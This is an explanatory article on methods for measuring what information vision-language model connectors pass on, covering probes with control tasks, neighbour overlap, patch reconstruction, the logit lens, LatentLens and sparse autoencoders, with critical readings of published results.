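### How averaging can hide a fact

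Step 2 looks like a technicality, but it can decide the result. Joining LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens gives a vector of 2.4 million numbers, and a probe with that many weights can fit a few thousand training images almost regardless of their labels. Averaging gives a manageable 4,096 numbers but discards position and dilutes small objects. If an edit to the image changes only $M$ of $N$ tokens, the average changes by

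$$\Delta \bar t \approx \frac{M}{N}\,\Delta \bar t_{\text{object}},$$

where $\Delta \bar t_{\text{object}}$ is the mean change in those $M$ tokens. For a traffic light that covers 4 of 576 tokens, 0.7 percent of the change is left.

Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, tested how much information is lost when a frozen vision encoder's patch vectors are combined into one. Each image showed one small target among 10 to 50 distractors, and a probe had to identify the target's colour and shape in both the original image and an edited copy. Using the average of the patch vectors, or the encoder's own summary vector, the probe got at most 3.5 percent of these pairs right, close to the 2.8 percent expected from guessing. It got 93.5 percent right when a single trained query weighted the patches,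 and 99.3 percent when only the patches on the target were averaged. The patch vectors therefore contained the target's colour and shape, but an analyst with only the first result would have concluded that the encoder had not captured this information. On colour questions about real photographs, the gain was smaller, from about 4 to 17 percent.

Theodoridis and colleagues found a compromise for left-or-right questions that needs little computation. They averaged the two sides of the image separately and joined the two averages. One task was to tell which blinker of a truck was on. Probes on the vision encoder stayed near chance with a single average, but with two, corrected accuracy at a distance of five metres reached about 85 percent in Ovis2.5 and 73 percent in Qwen3-VL.

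### Controls

A probe has trained weights of its own, so a high score may partly reflect what the probe learned instead of what the vectors made easy to read. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe of the same kind on random labels. They define

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

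In tests on part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than multi-layer ones at similar accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats low selectivity as inconclusive, since the probe may have used features unrelated to the task.

Control tasks come from language research, where each distinct word gets a fixed random label and the same words reappear in the test set. They need adapting for images. If every image gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new images, so control accuracy is at chance by construction and selectivity adds no information beyond accuracy on the real task. A visual equivalent would give each object category a fixed random label.

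A control task with random labels can still mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its probe scored 74.48 percent on random word labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task, although other tests in the paper suggested that the probe itself contributed little. The paper's explanation is that the vectors identify the word, so a probe can use them to look up the word's random label. Visual tokens that identify objects would cause the same problem. A useful second baseline is an untrained connector of the same design, which shows how much a probe can get from the architecture and the patch vectors alone.

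For a probe that predicts numbers, such as the corners of a box around an object, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) offers a version based on error:

$$\text{error reduction} = 1-\frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the control task}}.$$

For the control, the researchers shuffle the target values among the training examples and average over ten shuffles. If the average error is 0.06 on real boxes and 0.24 on shuffled ones, the relative reduction is 0.75.

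Theodoridis and colleagues also found that probes trained on simulated pedestrians mostly still worked on photographs of real streets. In another test, they added a probe's weights to the activations inside the language model and asked the model to describe the scene. This could remove a pedestrian from the description or add another, while most other details stayed the same. Adding the orientation probes' weights had no such effect, which fits the low accuracy of those probes.

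### Spatial information in two Q-Formers

The best-known probing study of connectors is *Lost in Space* (Pantazopoulos, Suglia and colleagues, 2024). It tests whether the Q-Formers of BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, models that few developers would now choose, preserve information about where things are in an image. The researchers concatenated the Q-Formers' output vectors and trained a single linear layer on three tasks.

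In RefCOCOg, the probe predicts the coordinates of a box around an object described by a phrase. In VSR, it predicts whether a caption about the relative position of two objects is true. Pantazopoulos and colleagues designed the third task, Region Cell Matching, to be easier. They divided each image into a 3 × 3 grid and paired a description of an object with the name of a cell, such as "middle right". The probe predicts whether the object is in that cell. They balanced the cells and the true and false examples so that guessing gives 50 percent accuracy.

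They then trained the Q-Former together with the probe. The table gives test scores in percent.

| Q-Former | What they trained | RefCOCOg | VSR | Region Cell Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | probe only | 30.3 | 65.0 | 69.5 |
| BLIP-2 | probe and Q-Former | 71.7 | 80.5 | 81.4 |
| InstructBLIP | probe only | 19.9 | 55.7 | 63.1 |
| InstructBLIP | probe and Q-Former | 69.3 | 77.0 | 80.9 |

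People score 95.4 percent on VSR and 92.3 on Region Cell Matching. ViLT, a model of similar size that works on image patches without a resampler, scored 68.9, 71.5 and 83.3 percent on the three tasks.

Probes on intermediate layers gave no evidence that earlier layers of the Q-Former held positions that later ones dropped. Accuracy rose towards the last layers in BLIP-2 and varied within a narrow range in InstructBLIP. A four-layer probe, which tests whether one linear layer was too weak, left BLIP-2's score on VSR at 65.0 and raised its score on Region Cell Matching by about one point. InstructBLIP's score on Region Cell Matching rose more, from 63.1 to 69.3, but Pantazopoulos and colleagues suspect that the larger probe was learning the spatial task itself. On RefCOCOg the paper prints the same four-layer score, 34.49, for both models, which may be a copying error.

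Across object categories, the frozen BLIP-2 Q-Former did better the larger the objects were and worse the further they were from the centre of the image. Pantazopoulos and colleagues infer that it summarises the most central things in a picture. These averages don't show what individual learned queries attend to.

Two details limit how far the results carry over to complete models. The Q-Former received the phrase or caption along with the image, so that the probe wouldn't have to combine them itself. The BLIP-2 Q-Former had also completed only the first of its two training stages, while the one in the finished model has completed both and receives no text. The InstructBLIP results are closer to the model as people use it.

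The full InstructBLIP model scored 61 percent on VSR, compared with 55.7 for the linear probe. Unless the language model used cues in the wording of the captions, it extracted something from the visual tokens that the probe missed. On Region Cell Matching, the full model scored 51 percent, no better than guessing, although a linear probe on the same connector's output reached 63.1.

### What joint training shows

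It is tempting to read the jump from 19.9 to 69.3 percent as proof that the positions were in InstructBLIP's visual tokens after all. They may not have been. Write the connector as $C_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, the patch vectors as $V$, the fact as $F$ and the probe as $p_w$. The frozen experiment and the joint one minimise different things:

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(p_w(C_{\theta_0}(V)),F\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{w,\,\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(p_w(C_{\theta}(V)),F\big).$$

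In the first case, $\theta_0$ are the weights from the original training, and the probe can use only the information they pass on. In the second, training can change which patches the learned queries read and what information they extract, so the connector that scores 69.3 percent is no longer the original one.

The joint result shows that 32 vectors can hold the positions, and that the encoder's output contained them, since the Q-Former has no other source of image information. This rules out insufficient capacity and missing input as explanations for the low frozen scores. Pantazopoulos and colleagues blame the training objectives, because matching images to captions rarely requires knowing where an object is.

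In a parallel case, *UniSpace* (2026) examined a vision encoder and found that the deeper the layer, the harder it was for small networks to recover the original pixels. When the researchers replaced the encoder's first linear map with a new one and kept every later block frozen, pixel detail could reach the deep layers. They conclude that the encoder normally suppresses this detail, even though its blocks can carry it.

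A Q-Former can still fail when it is trained jointly with the language model. In *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked video models whether a clip was running forwards or backwards. A probe on the frozen video encoder InternVideo2 was right 81.1 percent of the time. They trained different connectors on the same task, along with small updates to the language model. The Q-Former stayed close to 50 percent with both 256 and 1,024 visual tokens. An MLP that kept all 16 time steps and averaged over neighbouring parts of the picture to save tokens reached 92.0 percent with 256 tokens and 95.1 percent with 1,024. With 256 tokens, merging the time steps down to four and keeping more of each frame gave 78.8 percent.

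Han and colleagues conclude that the Q-Former disrupts information about time, which is a fair description for this training recipe. But the direction of a clip is a single bit, which 256 tokens surely have room for, so the failure more likely lies in what the Q-Former learned. Their results also show how much a probe can underestimate the information in an encoder's output. The encoder was frozen throughout, so the 95.1 percent came from the same encoder output on which the probe reached only 81.1 percent.

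Results like these may help explain why comparisons of connector designs disagree. *LLaVA-UHD v4* (2026) calls the published findings contradictory because the developers of the Honeybee model credited large gains to a connector that keeps neighbouring patches together, while the developers of MM1 found connector design almost irrelevant compared with image resolution and the number of visual tokens.

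### Probes on current models

Theodoridis and colleagues probed the projector's output in Ovis2.5, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, each with about two billion parameters, and in two fine-tuned Qwen2.5-generation models. The projector made little difference for most concepts. In Ovis2.5 and InternVL3.5, accuracy on counting pedestrians or traffic barrels dipped slightly at the projector and then recovered inside the language model. All image information in those two models has to cross the projector, so whatever the later layers recovered must have crossed it too. The dip therefore occurred, at least in large part, because the information was harder for the probes to read at that point.

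In InternVL3.5, probe accuracy also dropped sharply at the projector for orientation, such as whether a pedestrian was facing left or right, and in this case it did not recover. The projector may have lost the information, but the results would look the same if the information had passed through in a form that neither the probe nor the language model could use.

Counting may also depend on the number of visual tokens. Qwen3.8 merges patches so that each visual token covers 32 × 32 pixels. According to *ResVision* (2026), fine detail weakens within a single token's area, and counting gets worse once there are more objects than tokens.

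Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) connect probe results to behaviour in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*. They built images in which different cues point to different objects, for example by partly overlaying one picture on another or by blending the coarse structure of one with the fine detail of another. They then prompted models from the Qwen3.5, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 4 families to follow a particular cue. The models followed text written across the image more than 98 percent of the time. Prompts worked at most 68 percent of the time for choosing between foreground and background or between coarse and fine structure, in the models the researchers later tried to steer by other means. Linear probes could only weakly decode several of the cues that models followed less reliably from the visual tokens, so a prompt had little information to select.

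Gavrikov and colleagues then trained a few extra vectors and appended them to the patches in the frozen vision encoder. This raised the share of answers that followed the chosen cue to between 87 and 99 percent, so the frozen model could act on cues that it normally passes on poorly. It is less clear how much of the gain came from better visual tokens, because the extra vectors also pass through the connector and then act on the language model like a trained prompt.

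### Comparing nearest neighbours

A probe needs labels and a fact to test. Li and colleagues, in *Lost in Embeddings*, wanted a measure that needs neither. For each image they average the patch vectors into one vector and the visual tokens into another. They find the image's $k$ nearest neighbours in a collection, once with each kind of vector, and count how many appear in both lists. If $\mathcal{N}_{\text{before}}(x,k)$ and $\mathcal{N}_{\text{after}}(x,k)$ are the two sets of neighbours of image $x$, the overlap is

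$$R(x,k)=\frac{\big|\mathcal{N}_{\text{before}}(x,k)\cap\mathcal{N}_{\text{after}}(x,k)\big|}{k}.$$

Suppose $k=3$ and the nearest neighbours of a beach photograph are images A, B and C before the connector and A, C and D after it. Two of the three are shared, so the overlap is 0.67. The final measure averages the overlap over all images. If the connector made each image's neighbours random, the expected overlap would be $k/(n-1)$ for a collection of $n$ images, or about 1 percent for $k=100$ and $n=10{,}000$.

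Li and colleagues applied the measure to LLaVA, Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL with images from three question-answering datasets. LLaVA and Idefics2 kept around half of their neighbours, and LLaVA's highest value was 61.6 percent. Qwen2.5-VL lost almost 90 percent of its neighbours.

These values depend on how the analyst compares the images. Li and colleagues tried three methods with vectors of LLaVA's dimensions. For $k=10$, the overlap was 55 percent with averaged vectors, 49 percent with all the vectors kept separate, and 38 percent with all vectors kept and scaled to equal length, although they called the differences between methods minimal.

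To test whether losing neighbours also means losing content, we can search for photographs of the same bird species in a collection that covers 200 species. The table gives the percentage of searches that returned the right species at least once in the top five results, with similarity measured first by Euclidean distance and then by inner product.

| Model | Overlap, $k=100$ | Euclidean, before → after | Inner product, before → after |
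|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.40 | 21.8 → 17.2 | 24.8 → 20.5 |
| Idefics2 | 0.39 | 30.8 → 25.3 | 31.0 → 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.08 | 11.7 → 26.4 | 24.2 → 26.7 |

For LLaVA, the Euclidean figures show a relative fall of 21 percent, but the paper's text gives 41.4 percent. The latter matches the fall in how often the first result was correct under the inner product, from 9.46 to 5.54 percent.

Qwen2.5-VL kept the fewest neighbours, yet its searches improved. Since a connector can't add information, it must have rearranged the vectors so that photographs of the same species were closer together. Even this seems to overstate the change, because Qwen2.5-VL's patch vectors already gave 24.2 percent under the inner product (last column). Much of the species information was therefore present before the connector, but Euclidean distance didn't reveal it. Low overlap is only a reason to look more closely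 at a connector.

Li and colleagues suggest that the difference between the models comes from training. Qwen's developers trained the vision encoder along with the rest of the model, so nothing forced its output to be well organised before the connector. LLaVA's encoder was frozen, and had already learned to place similar images near each other.

Within each model, images that kept more of their neighbours had slightly better search results. The rank correlations were about 0.1 for LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL and between 0.2 and 0.3 for Idefics2. With thousands of images, correlations this small are statistically significant, but they are of little use for predicting the result for any one image.

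Researchers have since tried related measures. *Seeing Before Answering* (2026) computes the entropy of a set of averaged image vectors before and after the projector. This entropy is high when the images spread evenly over many directions, so stretching a few directions lowers it even if no information is lost. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) compared neighbours for individual patches in PaliGemma. Their comparison illustrates the idea but can't measure the connector's effect, because they picked the patches by hand and took the "before" vectors from the start of the vision encoder. Any change therefore includes the effect of the whole encoder.

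### Reconstructing the patch vectors

Neighbour overlap gives one number per image. To see where in the picture information goes missing, Li and colleagues trained a network $g$ to predict the original patch vectors from the connector's output $Z$. The loss for patch $i$ is the squared distance between the original vector $v_i$ and the prediction:

$$\mathcal{L}_i=\big\lVert v_i-g(Z)_i\big\rVert_2^2 .$$

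If a patch vector had two numbers, $(1.0, -0.5)$, and the network predicted $(0.8, -0.1)$, the loss would be $0.04+0.16=0.20$. Training minimises the sum of these losses over all patches and images while the VLM stays frozen. The analyst can then map the losses over new images. A low loss shows that most of the patch vector is still recoverable, but a high loss does not prove that the connector lost anything.

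The network's design must suit the connector. A three-layer MLP with 27 million parameters was enough for LLaVA's projector, which handles each patch separately. Li and colleagues used transformers with more than 840 million parameters for Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL, whose connectors reduce the number of vectors. They trained all three networks on photographs from COCO, after standardising the vectors on both sides of the connector.

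They then compared the losses with the quality of captions, measured by CIDEr, a score for similarity to captions written by people.

| Model | Loss on COCO | CIDEr, all images | CIDEr, quarter with highest loss | CIDEr, quarter with lowest loss | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.087 | 81.3 | 74.0 | 87.0 | −0.08 |
| Idefics2 | 0.796 | 53.6 | 40.8 | 66.1 | −0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.069 | 13.0 | 12.5 | 13.6 | 0.00 |

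Models with a lower loss wrote better captions by this measure, but three models are too few to establish a trend. Qwen2.5-VL's score also reflects more than its connector, since Li and colleagues found the model very sensitive to the wording of the caption request. Comparing images within a single model is more informative. The gap between the easiest and hardest quarter of images is large for Idefics2, but it could have another cause, since a cluttered photograph may be both harder to reconstruct and harder to describe.

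VizWiz, a dataset of photographs and questions from blind people, allows a more specific test because a mask marks the part of each picture that shows the answer. LLaVA's answers tended to be less accurate when the loss was higher in the masked area and slightly more accurate when it was higher elsewhere, as one would expect if the connector sometimes drops the detail the question is about. In Idefics2, a higher loss anywhere was associated with worse answers, and Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear relation. In one example, LLaVA was asked for the fifth number in a photographed row. It answered 18 instead of 8, and patches on the 8 were among the ten with the highest loss. However, the published maps plot only the difference in length between the original and predicted vectors, and two vectors of equal length can point in quite different directions.

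### When the reconstruction network is at fault

The losses of the three models are not comparable because LLaVA's was measured with an MLP and those of Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL with transformers. When the paper tested both kinds of network on the same LLaVA visual tokens from VizWiz images, the MLP had a loss of 0.050 and a transformer with 40 million parameters had a loss of 0.237. The connector was identical, so the choice of network alone made the loss almost five times as large.

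Qwen2.5-VL's loss is also suspicious because it is exactly 1.069 on COCO and on all four other datasets. Each number in a standardised vector has a mean of about zero and a variance of about one, so a network that ignored its input and always predicted the average would have a loss of about 1 per number. The reported losses appear to be averages per number. Most likely the reconstruction network for Qwen2.5-VL learned almost nothing, which would also explain why its losses don't correlate with captions or answers. If the connector had destroyed the patch vectors, it could hardly have improved the search for birds. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate loss in the connector from the limits of the reconstruction network.

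When Li and colleagues used only rotations to fit the averaged vectors from before the connector to those from after it, the order of the models changed. LLaVA had the largest error, at 16.6, compared with 4.9 for Idefics2 and 4.4 for Qwen2.5-VL. Differences in scale between the models may explain some of this gap. Li and colleagues also tried to rebuild LLaVA's images pixel by pixel. The error was 0.213 from patch vectors and 0.244 from visual tokens, but they considered the experiment inconclusive.

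Some of these problems have simple remedies. Dividing the loss by the variance of the patch vectors shows whether a network beats the constant prediction. Training the same network to reconstruct the patch vectors from an input known to contain them, such as a random invertible linear transformation of those vectors, shows how much error the network itself adds. For connectors that merge patches, this input must be arranged into as many tokens as the connector outputs. Different starting weights can also produce different maps. *Pixel Decodability Is Not a Compression Signal* (2026), which reconstructs pixels from the keys and values that a language model stores for visual tokens, trains two networks per layer from different random seeds and uses their agreement to estimate how reliable the scores are.

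Even with a well-trained network, squared error treats all variation alike. The colour of a distant traffic light may account for a tiny part of the variation in a patch vector, so a connector could discard it and barely increase the error. A connector could also increase the error a great deal by discarding information that no question will ever concern. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) makes the related argument that, in models trained to produce internal vectors that match visual targets, a small squared error or a high cosine similarity guarantees neither that the vectors keep what the task needs nor that they drop the rest.

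Combining two of the methods avoids this problem. The analyst trains a probe for the traffic light's colour on the original patch vectors, then applies it unchanged to the reconstructed ones. If the probe still predicts the colour correctly on new pairs of images that differ only in the colour of the light, information about the colour passed through the connector, even if the total loss is large.

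## Putting the content of visual tokens into words

Because visual tokens have the same width as the language model's word vectors, an analyst can compare them directly and list the words each visual token most resembles. Unlike a trained probe, this method needs no labelled images and can reveal content that nobody was looking for.

### The logit lens

The logit lens treats a vector from the middle of the language model as if it came from the last layer. For visual token $i$ after layer $\ell$:

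1. Take the residual stream vector $h_i^{(\ell)}$ and apply the model's final normalisation.
2. Multiply the result by the output matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives one score per vocabulary token.
3. Turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax.
4. List the tokens with the highest probabilities.

$$p_i^{(\ell)}=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_i^{(\ell)})\big)$$

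Suppose vectors had two numbers and the vocabulary had three words, with rows (2, 1) for "cat", (2, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1) for "the". A normalised vector of (1.2, 0.7) gets scores of 3.1, 2.4 and 0.7, so the probabilities are 0.63, 0.31 and 0.06, and the label is "cat". The analyst can also choose one word and plot its probability for every patch, which gives a rough map of where that object is.

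The logit lens often returns nonsense at the input layer, where visual tokens come straight from the connector. Training shapes $W_U$ to score vectors that have passed through every layer, and earlier vectors may hold the same content in different directions. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) calls this failure a blind spot at the point where the model begins to combine image and text.

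Later layers are also hard to read, because the output matrix predicts the next word and the training loss does not cover predictions at visual positions. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) point out in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* that the loss therefore does not reward keeping image content in readable form at those positions. In one test, on a patch showing the printed word "couch", the lens returned "potato", a plausible next word.

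One alternative is to compare visual tokens with the word embeddings at the language model's input. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) did this in LLaVA, InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL models. In the shallow and middle layers, this method placed the correct object label among the top five matches more often than the logit lens did.

### What the lens showed in LLaVA

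Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, applied the logit lens to LLaVA-1.5 7B, using 170 photographs that each contained a large object. They measured the share of the object's patches that had the object's name as their top word. This share averaged 23.7 percent in the best layer for each image, which was on average layer 25.7 of 33. In Qwen2-VL 2B, the share was only 6.5 percent, again in the later layers.

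Choosing the best layer separately for each image raises these figures, but requiring an exact match with the object's name lowers them. For a patterned sweater, for example, the top tokens included "diam", presumably the start of "diamond", which would count as a miss under exact matching.

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki report that the lens often works poorly on Qwen2.5-VL as well. They attribute this to image information spreading from visual tokens to text tokens, but attention copies information without deleting it from the source. A simpler explanation seems to be that training doesn't reward visual tokens for predicting words. When they added a loss that rewarded an object's visual tokens for predicting its name, the maps became much sharper, while accuracy on visual questions stayed about the same.

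### Removing the tokens at an object's position

Neo and colleagues also tested whether LLaVA needs the visual tokens at an object's position. They replaced these tokens with the average visual token from 50,000 other images, which removes their specific content but keeps their typical size. They used only images where the model recognised the object normally but failed when noise covered it, which excluded photographs where the model could identify the object from its surroundings.

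The model then had to describe the image, say whether the object was present, or answer an open question such as "What is on the bed?". The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that became wrong.

| Visual tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes or no | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the object | 12.6 | 33.3 | 15.4 | 33.3 |
| On the object and next to it | 33.4 | 71.8 | 51.3 | 86.7 |
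| Up to two tokens away | 60 | 76.9 | 64.1 | 92.2 |
| Highest gradient scores | 40 | 48.7 | 35.9 | 50.0 |
| Random | 40 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Unusually long vectors | 3.1 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 |

Earlier research had suggested that a few background tokens with long vectors hold a summary of the whole image. If so, LLaVA hardly needed that summary to identify objects. Most of the information was in the tokens on and around the object. After the researchers replaced the object's own tokens, the model still gave the right answer in at least two thirds of cases, probably because the encoder had spread information to neighbouring patches.

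Neo and colleagues selected 4,318 images, but the LLaVA percentages for descriptions and yes-or-no questions probably come from about 40 images, because they are all multiples of 1/39 or 1/41. The results for a second model, LLaVA-Phi, seem to come from a larger sample and show the same pattern. Replacing the object's tokens and their neighbours spoiled 83 percent of LLaVA-Phi's descriptions, compared with 61 percent for 40 tokens chosen by gradient and 9 percent for 40 random ones.

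### Comparing visual tokens with words in context

The logit lens and the input embeddings both give each vocabulary token a single vector, whatever sentence it appears in. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) instead compares visual tokens with the vectors a language model computes for words as it processes a sentence.

1. Pass about three million short image descriptions, such as "stone tower with gold clocks", through the language model.
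2. Save the vector at each word position from eight layers, keeping at most 20 examples of each vocabulary token per layer. The store takes up about 26 GB.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between a visual token $h_i^{(\ell')}$ and every stored vector $r_{j,t}^{(\ell)}$, where $j$ is the description, $t$ the position in it and $\ell$ the layer:

$$s=\frac{h_i^{(\ell')}\cdot r_{j,t}^{(\ell)}}{\lVert h_i^{(\ell')}\rVert\,\lVert r_{j,t}^{(\ell)}\rVert}.$$

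4. Return the five closest matches, along with the descriptions they came from.

The layers $\ell$ and $\ell'$ can differ, so a visual token at the input can match a word from the middle of the model.

To score the results, the researchers showed GPT-5 the five words and the image, with a box around the visual token's patch and its eight neighbours. A token counted as interpretable if at least one word named something in the box, described a related concept, or named something elsewhere in the image. GPT-5 agreed with the researchers' own labels in 84 percent of 1,020 cases.

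The LatentLens study tested nine combinations of three language models (OLMo 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3 8B) and three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2), training only a three-layer MLP connector in each. It also tested six existing VLMs, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL 32B. Averaged over all 15 models and the layers studied, 68 percent of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32 percent with input embeddings and 24 percent with the logit lens.

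The table compares the methods on four of the combinations, in percent. The tuned lens is a version of the logit lens that first applies a trained linear correction at each layer.

| Language model and encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 and SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3 and DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2 and SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | 74.3 |
| OLMo and CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | 72.3 |

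The comparison somewhat favours LatentLens. The logit lens can return any vocabulary token, including fragments of computer code, while LatentLens returns only words from image descriptions, which are more likely to fit a picture by chance. But after 100 training steps, when the connector had learned very little, just 12 percent of tokens counted as interpretable, so chance matches can't explain most of the 68 percent.

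LatentLens did less well on some existing models, averaging 33 to 35 percent for Qwen2.5-VL 32B and LLaVA-NeXT 34B. In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues traced drops like these to a few stored vectors that were the nearest match for most visual tokens, whatever the image showed. Standardising each dimension, separately for visual tokens and stored vectors, removed the problem. Interpretability then stayed at roughly 50 to 80 percent across the layers of the three models they corrected. An analyst who sees the same label on most patches should therefore check the method before drawing conclusions about the model.

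The closest matches also help explain why the older lenses fail at the input. Visual tokens at the input most resembled words from the middle of the language model, often layer 8 or 16, where a word's vector already reflects its context. Fan and colleagues found something similar by comparing vector lengths. Visual tokens seem to enter the language model more like partly processed words than raw word embeddings.

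### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors by adding together a few features from a large dictionary, many of which people can label with a concept. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a common version:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b))\big),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b .$$

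Here $h$ is the original vector, $\hat h$ is the rebuilt vector, and $z$ holds the feature strengths, with all but the $K$ largest set to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature.

Venhoff and colleagues used autoencoders trained on text to find where visual tokens begin to match language features. They connected a CLIP encoder to Gemma 2 2B with a linear layer and trained only that layer, so the existing autoencoders for Gemma still fitted the language model. At each layer $\ell$ they measured the average error in rebuilding the $N$ visual tokens,

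$$E_\ell=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert h_i^{(\ell)}-\mathrm{SAE}_\ell(h_i^{(\ell)})\big\rVert_2^2 ,$$

and the share of dictionary features that were active. If visual tokens resemble text, both values should be close to those for text. GPT-4o also judged whether any of the three strongest features had a description that matched the image, after the researchers had removed features that were active too often to be informative.

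All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that visual tokens are misaligned with the language model's features before that layer. LatentLens seems to contradict this, since it finds readable visual tokens at the input. The results may differ partly because each autoencoder covers only the features of its own layer, while LatentLens can match an early visual token with a word from a later layer. Length may also matter, since Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens were often 10 to 100 times longer than text vectors, which can greatly increase a squared error but doesn't affect cosine similarity.

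The late convergence also depends on the language model. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, reproduced it in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, but in Llama 3.1 8B the visual tokens did not converge at any layer. Adding the autoencoder's error to the connector's training loss produced a close match from the first layer in both model families.

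This extra loss also let them check whether labels appeared in the right place. In the Gemma 2B model with a CLIP encoder, the visual token that most strongly activated an object's feature lay inside the object's bounding box only 20 percent of the time. With DINOv2, an encoder trained without text, the figure was 93 percent. Neo and colleagues found that LLaVA, which also uses CLIP, relied on the tokens around an object. A model can therefore depend on an object's patches even if the strongest label for the object appears elsewhere.

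### From a label to a claim about use

Like a probe's result, a readable label does not show that the model uses a concept. The concept also may not come from that patch. In a photograph of apples, Neo and colleagues found number words, possibly a count of the apples, at background positions. When they removed those visual tokens, the description did not change and the number words still appeared in the lens.

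Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown whether the labels from LatentLens affect a model's output. In their own models, visual tokens from DINOv2 were about as interpretable as those from the other encoders, but the captions produced with DINOv2 were much worse, scoring 4.3 to 4.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6 to 7.1 for the others.

Editing the tokens is a more direct test. Kravets and colleagues added the text feature for one object, such as "dog", to the visual tokens at the position of another, such as a cat, to try to change what the model said about it. This fully succeeded on 59 of 100 images with DINOv2 and the extra training loss, but on 3 with an ordinary connector. A feature that has a clear meaning in text may have little effect when added to visual tokens unless training has aligned the two.

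Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, removed objects instead. They took a text vector $t$ for the object and subtracted its direction from every visual token $h$ for which $h\cdot t$ was positive:

$$h' = h-\alpha\,\frac{h\cdot t}{\lVert t\rVert_2^2}\,t .$$

In LLaVA, this removed 86 percent of the objects the model had wrongly mentioned and 7 percent of those it had correctly mentioned. The edits changed the output, so the model does use something along these directions. The gap between the two figures is harder to interpret, because the researchers chose the layers and the strength $\alpha$ partly to leave correct objects alone. With much stronger edits, both kinds of object disappeared and the captions became nonsense.

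A visual token that cannot be read may still carry information. Most labels are nouns, and words for shape or texture made up less than one percent of LatentLens matches, perhaps because image descriptions seldom mention these properties. Krojer and colleagues also trained a connector only on questions about whether an object was at the top or bottom of the picture. The share of interpretable tokens fell by 34 percentage points, and the remaining labels were mostly generic words such as "upper" and "background". If the model learned the task, its visual tokens carried positions in a form that the method mostly could not read.

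To recover attributes that the usual labels miss, de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, start from the model's own answer to a question such as "Which word best describes the color of this object?". They average the object's visual tokens into a vector $\hat v$ and calculate how small changes in it would change the language model's final vector. The matrix $J$ holds these effects, averaged over a few images, and $\hat v_0$ is the average of $\hat v$ over the same images. The score for word $w$ is then

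$$z_w = u_w^{\top} J(\hat v-\hat v_0),$$

where $u_w$ is the word's row in the output matrix. For colours that did not appear in the 16 images used to estimate $J$, the method was right 51 percent of the time. Matching against input embeddings was right 26 percent of the time, and the full model 72 percent. For shapes, the figures were 54, 24 and 63 percent. Because $J$ comes from the model's own computation, it says more about use than a nearest word does. It is still only a linear approximation, and de Senneville and colleagues had to drop its constant term because that term outweighed the evidence from the image.

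Some unreadable tokens do appear to be dispensable. Fan and colleagues estimate that about 40 percent of visual tokens carry no information specific to the image. One group of these tokens was nearly identical across images, with cosine similarities above 0.95, and removing it from LLaVA-1.5 left the average benchmark score almost unchanged, at 52.8 compared with 52.7. This result is much stronger evidence that the tokens are dispensable than the lack of a sensible label is.

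### Q-Former outputs

Researchers have read the output of a Q-Former with the logit lens, but only to find out which objects an image contains. Jiang and colleagues applied the lens to InstructBLIP, which has 32 visual tokens, as well as to LLaVA. For each object name $o$, they took the highest probability over all visual tokens and layers:

$$c_o=\max_{i,\ell}\; p_i^{(\ell)}(o).$$

Objects in the image tended to have higher values than absent ones. This measure was better at telling real objects from invented ones in captions than the model's confidence in the words it produced, improving average precision by 47 percent for InstructBLIP and 22 percent for LLaVA.

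Removing invented objects worked best at layer 1 in InstructBLIP and layer 19 in LLaVA. This may mean that the Q-Former's output resembles word vectors at an earlier layer, but the two models also differ in other ways, including whether the language model was trained along with the connector.

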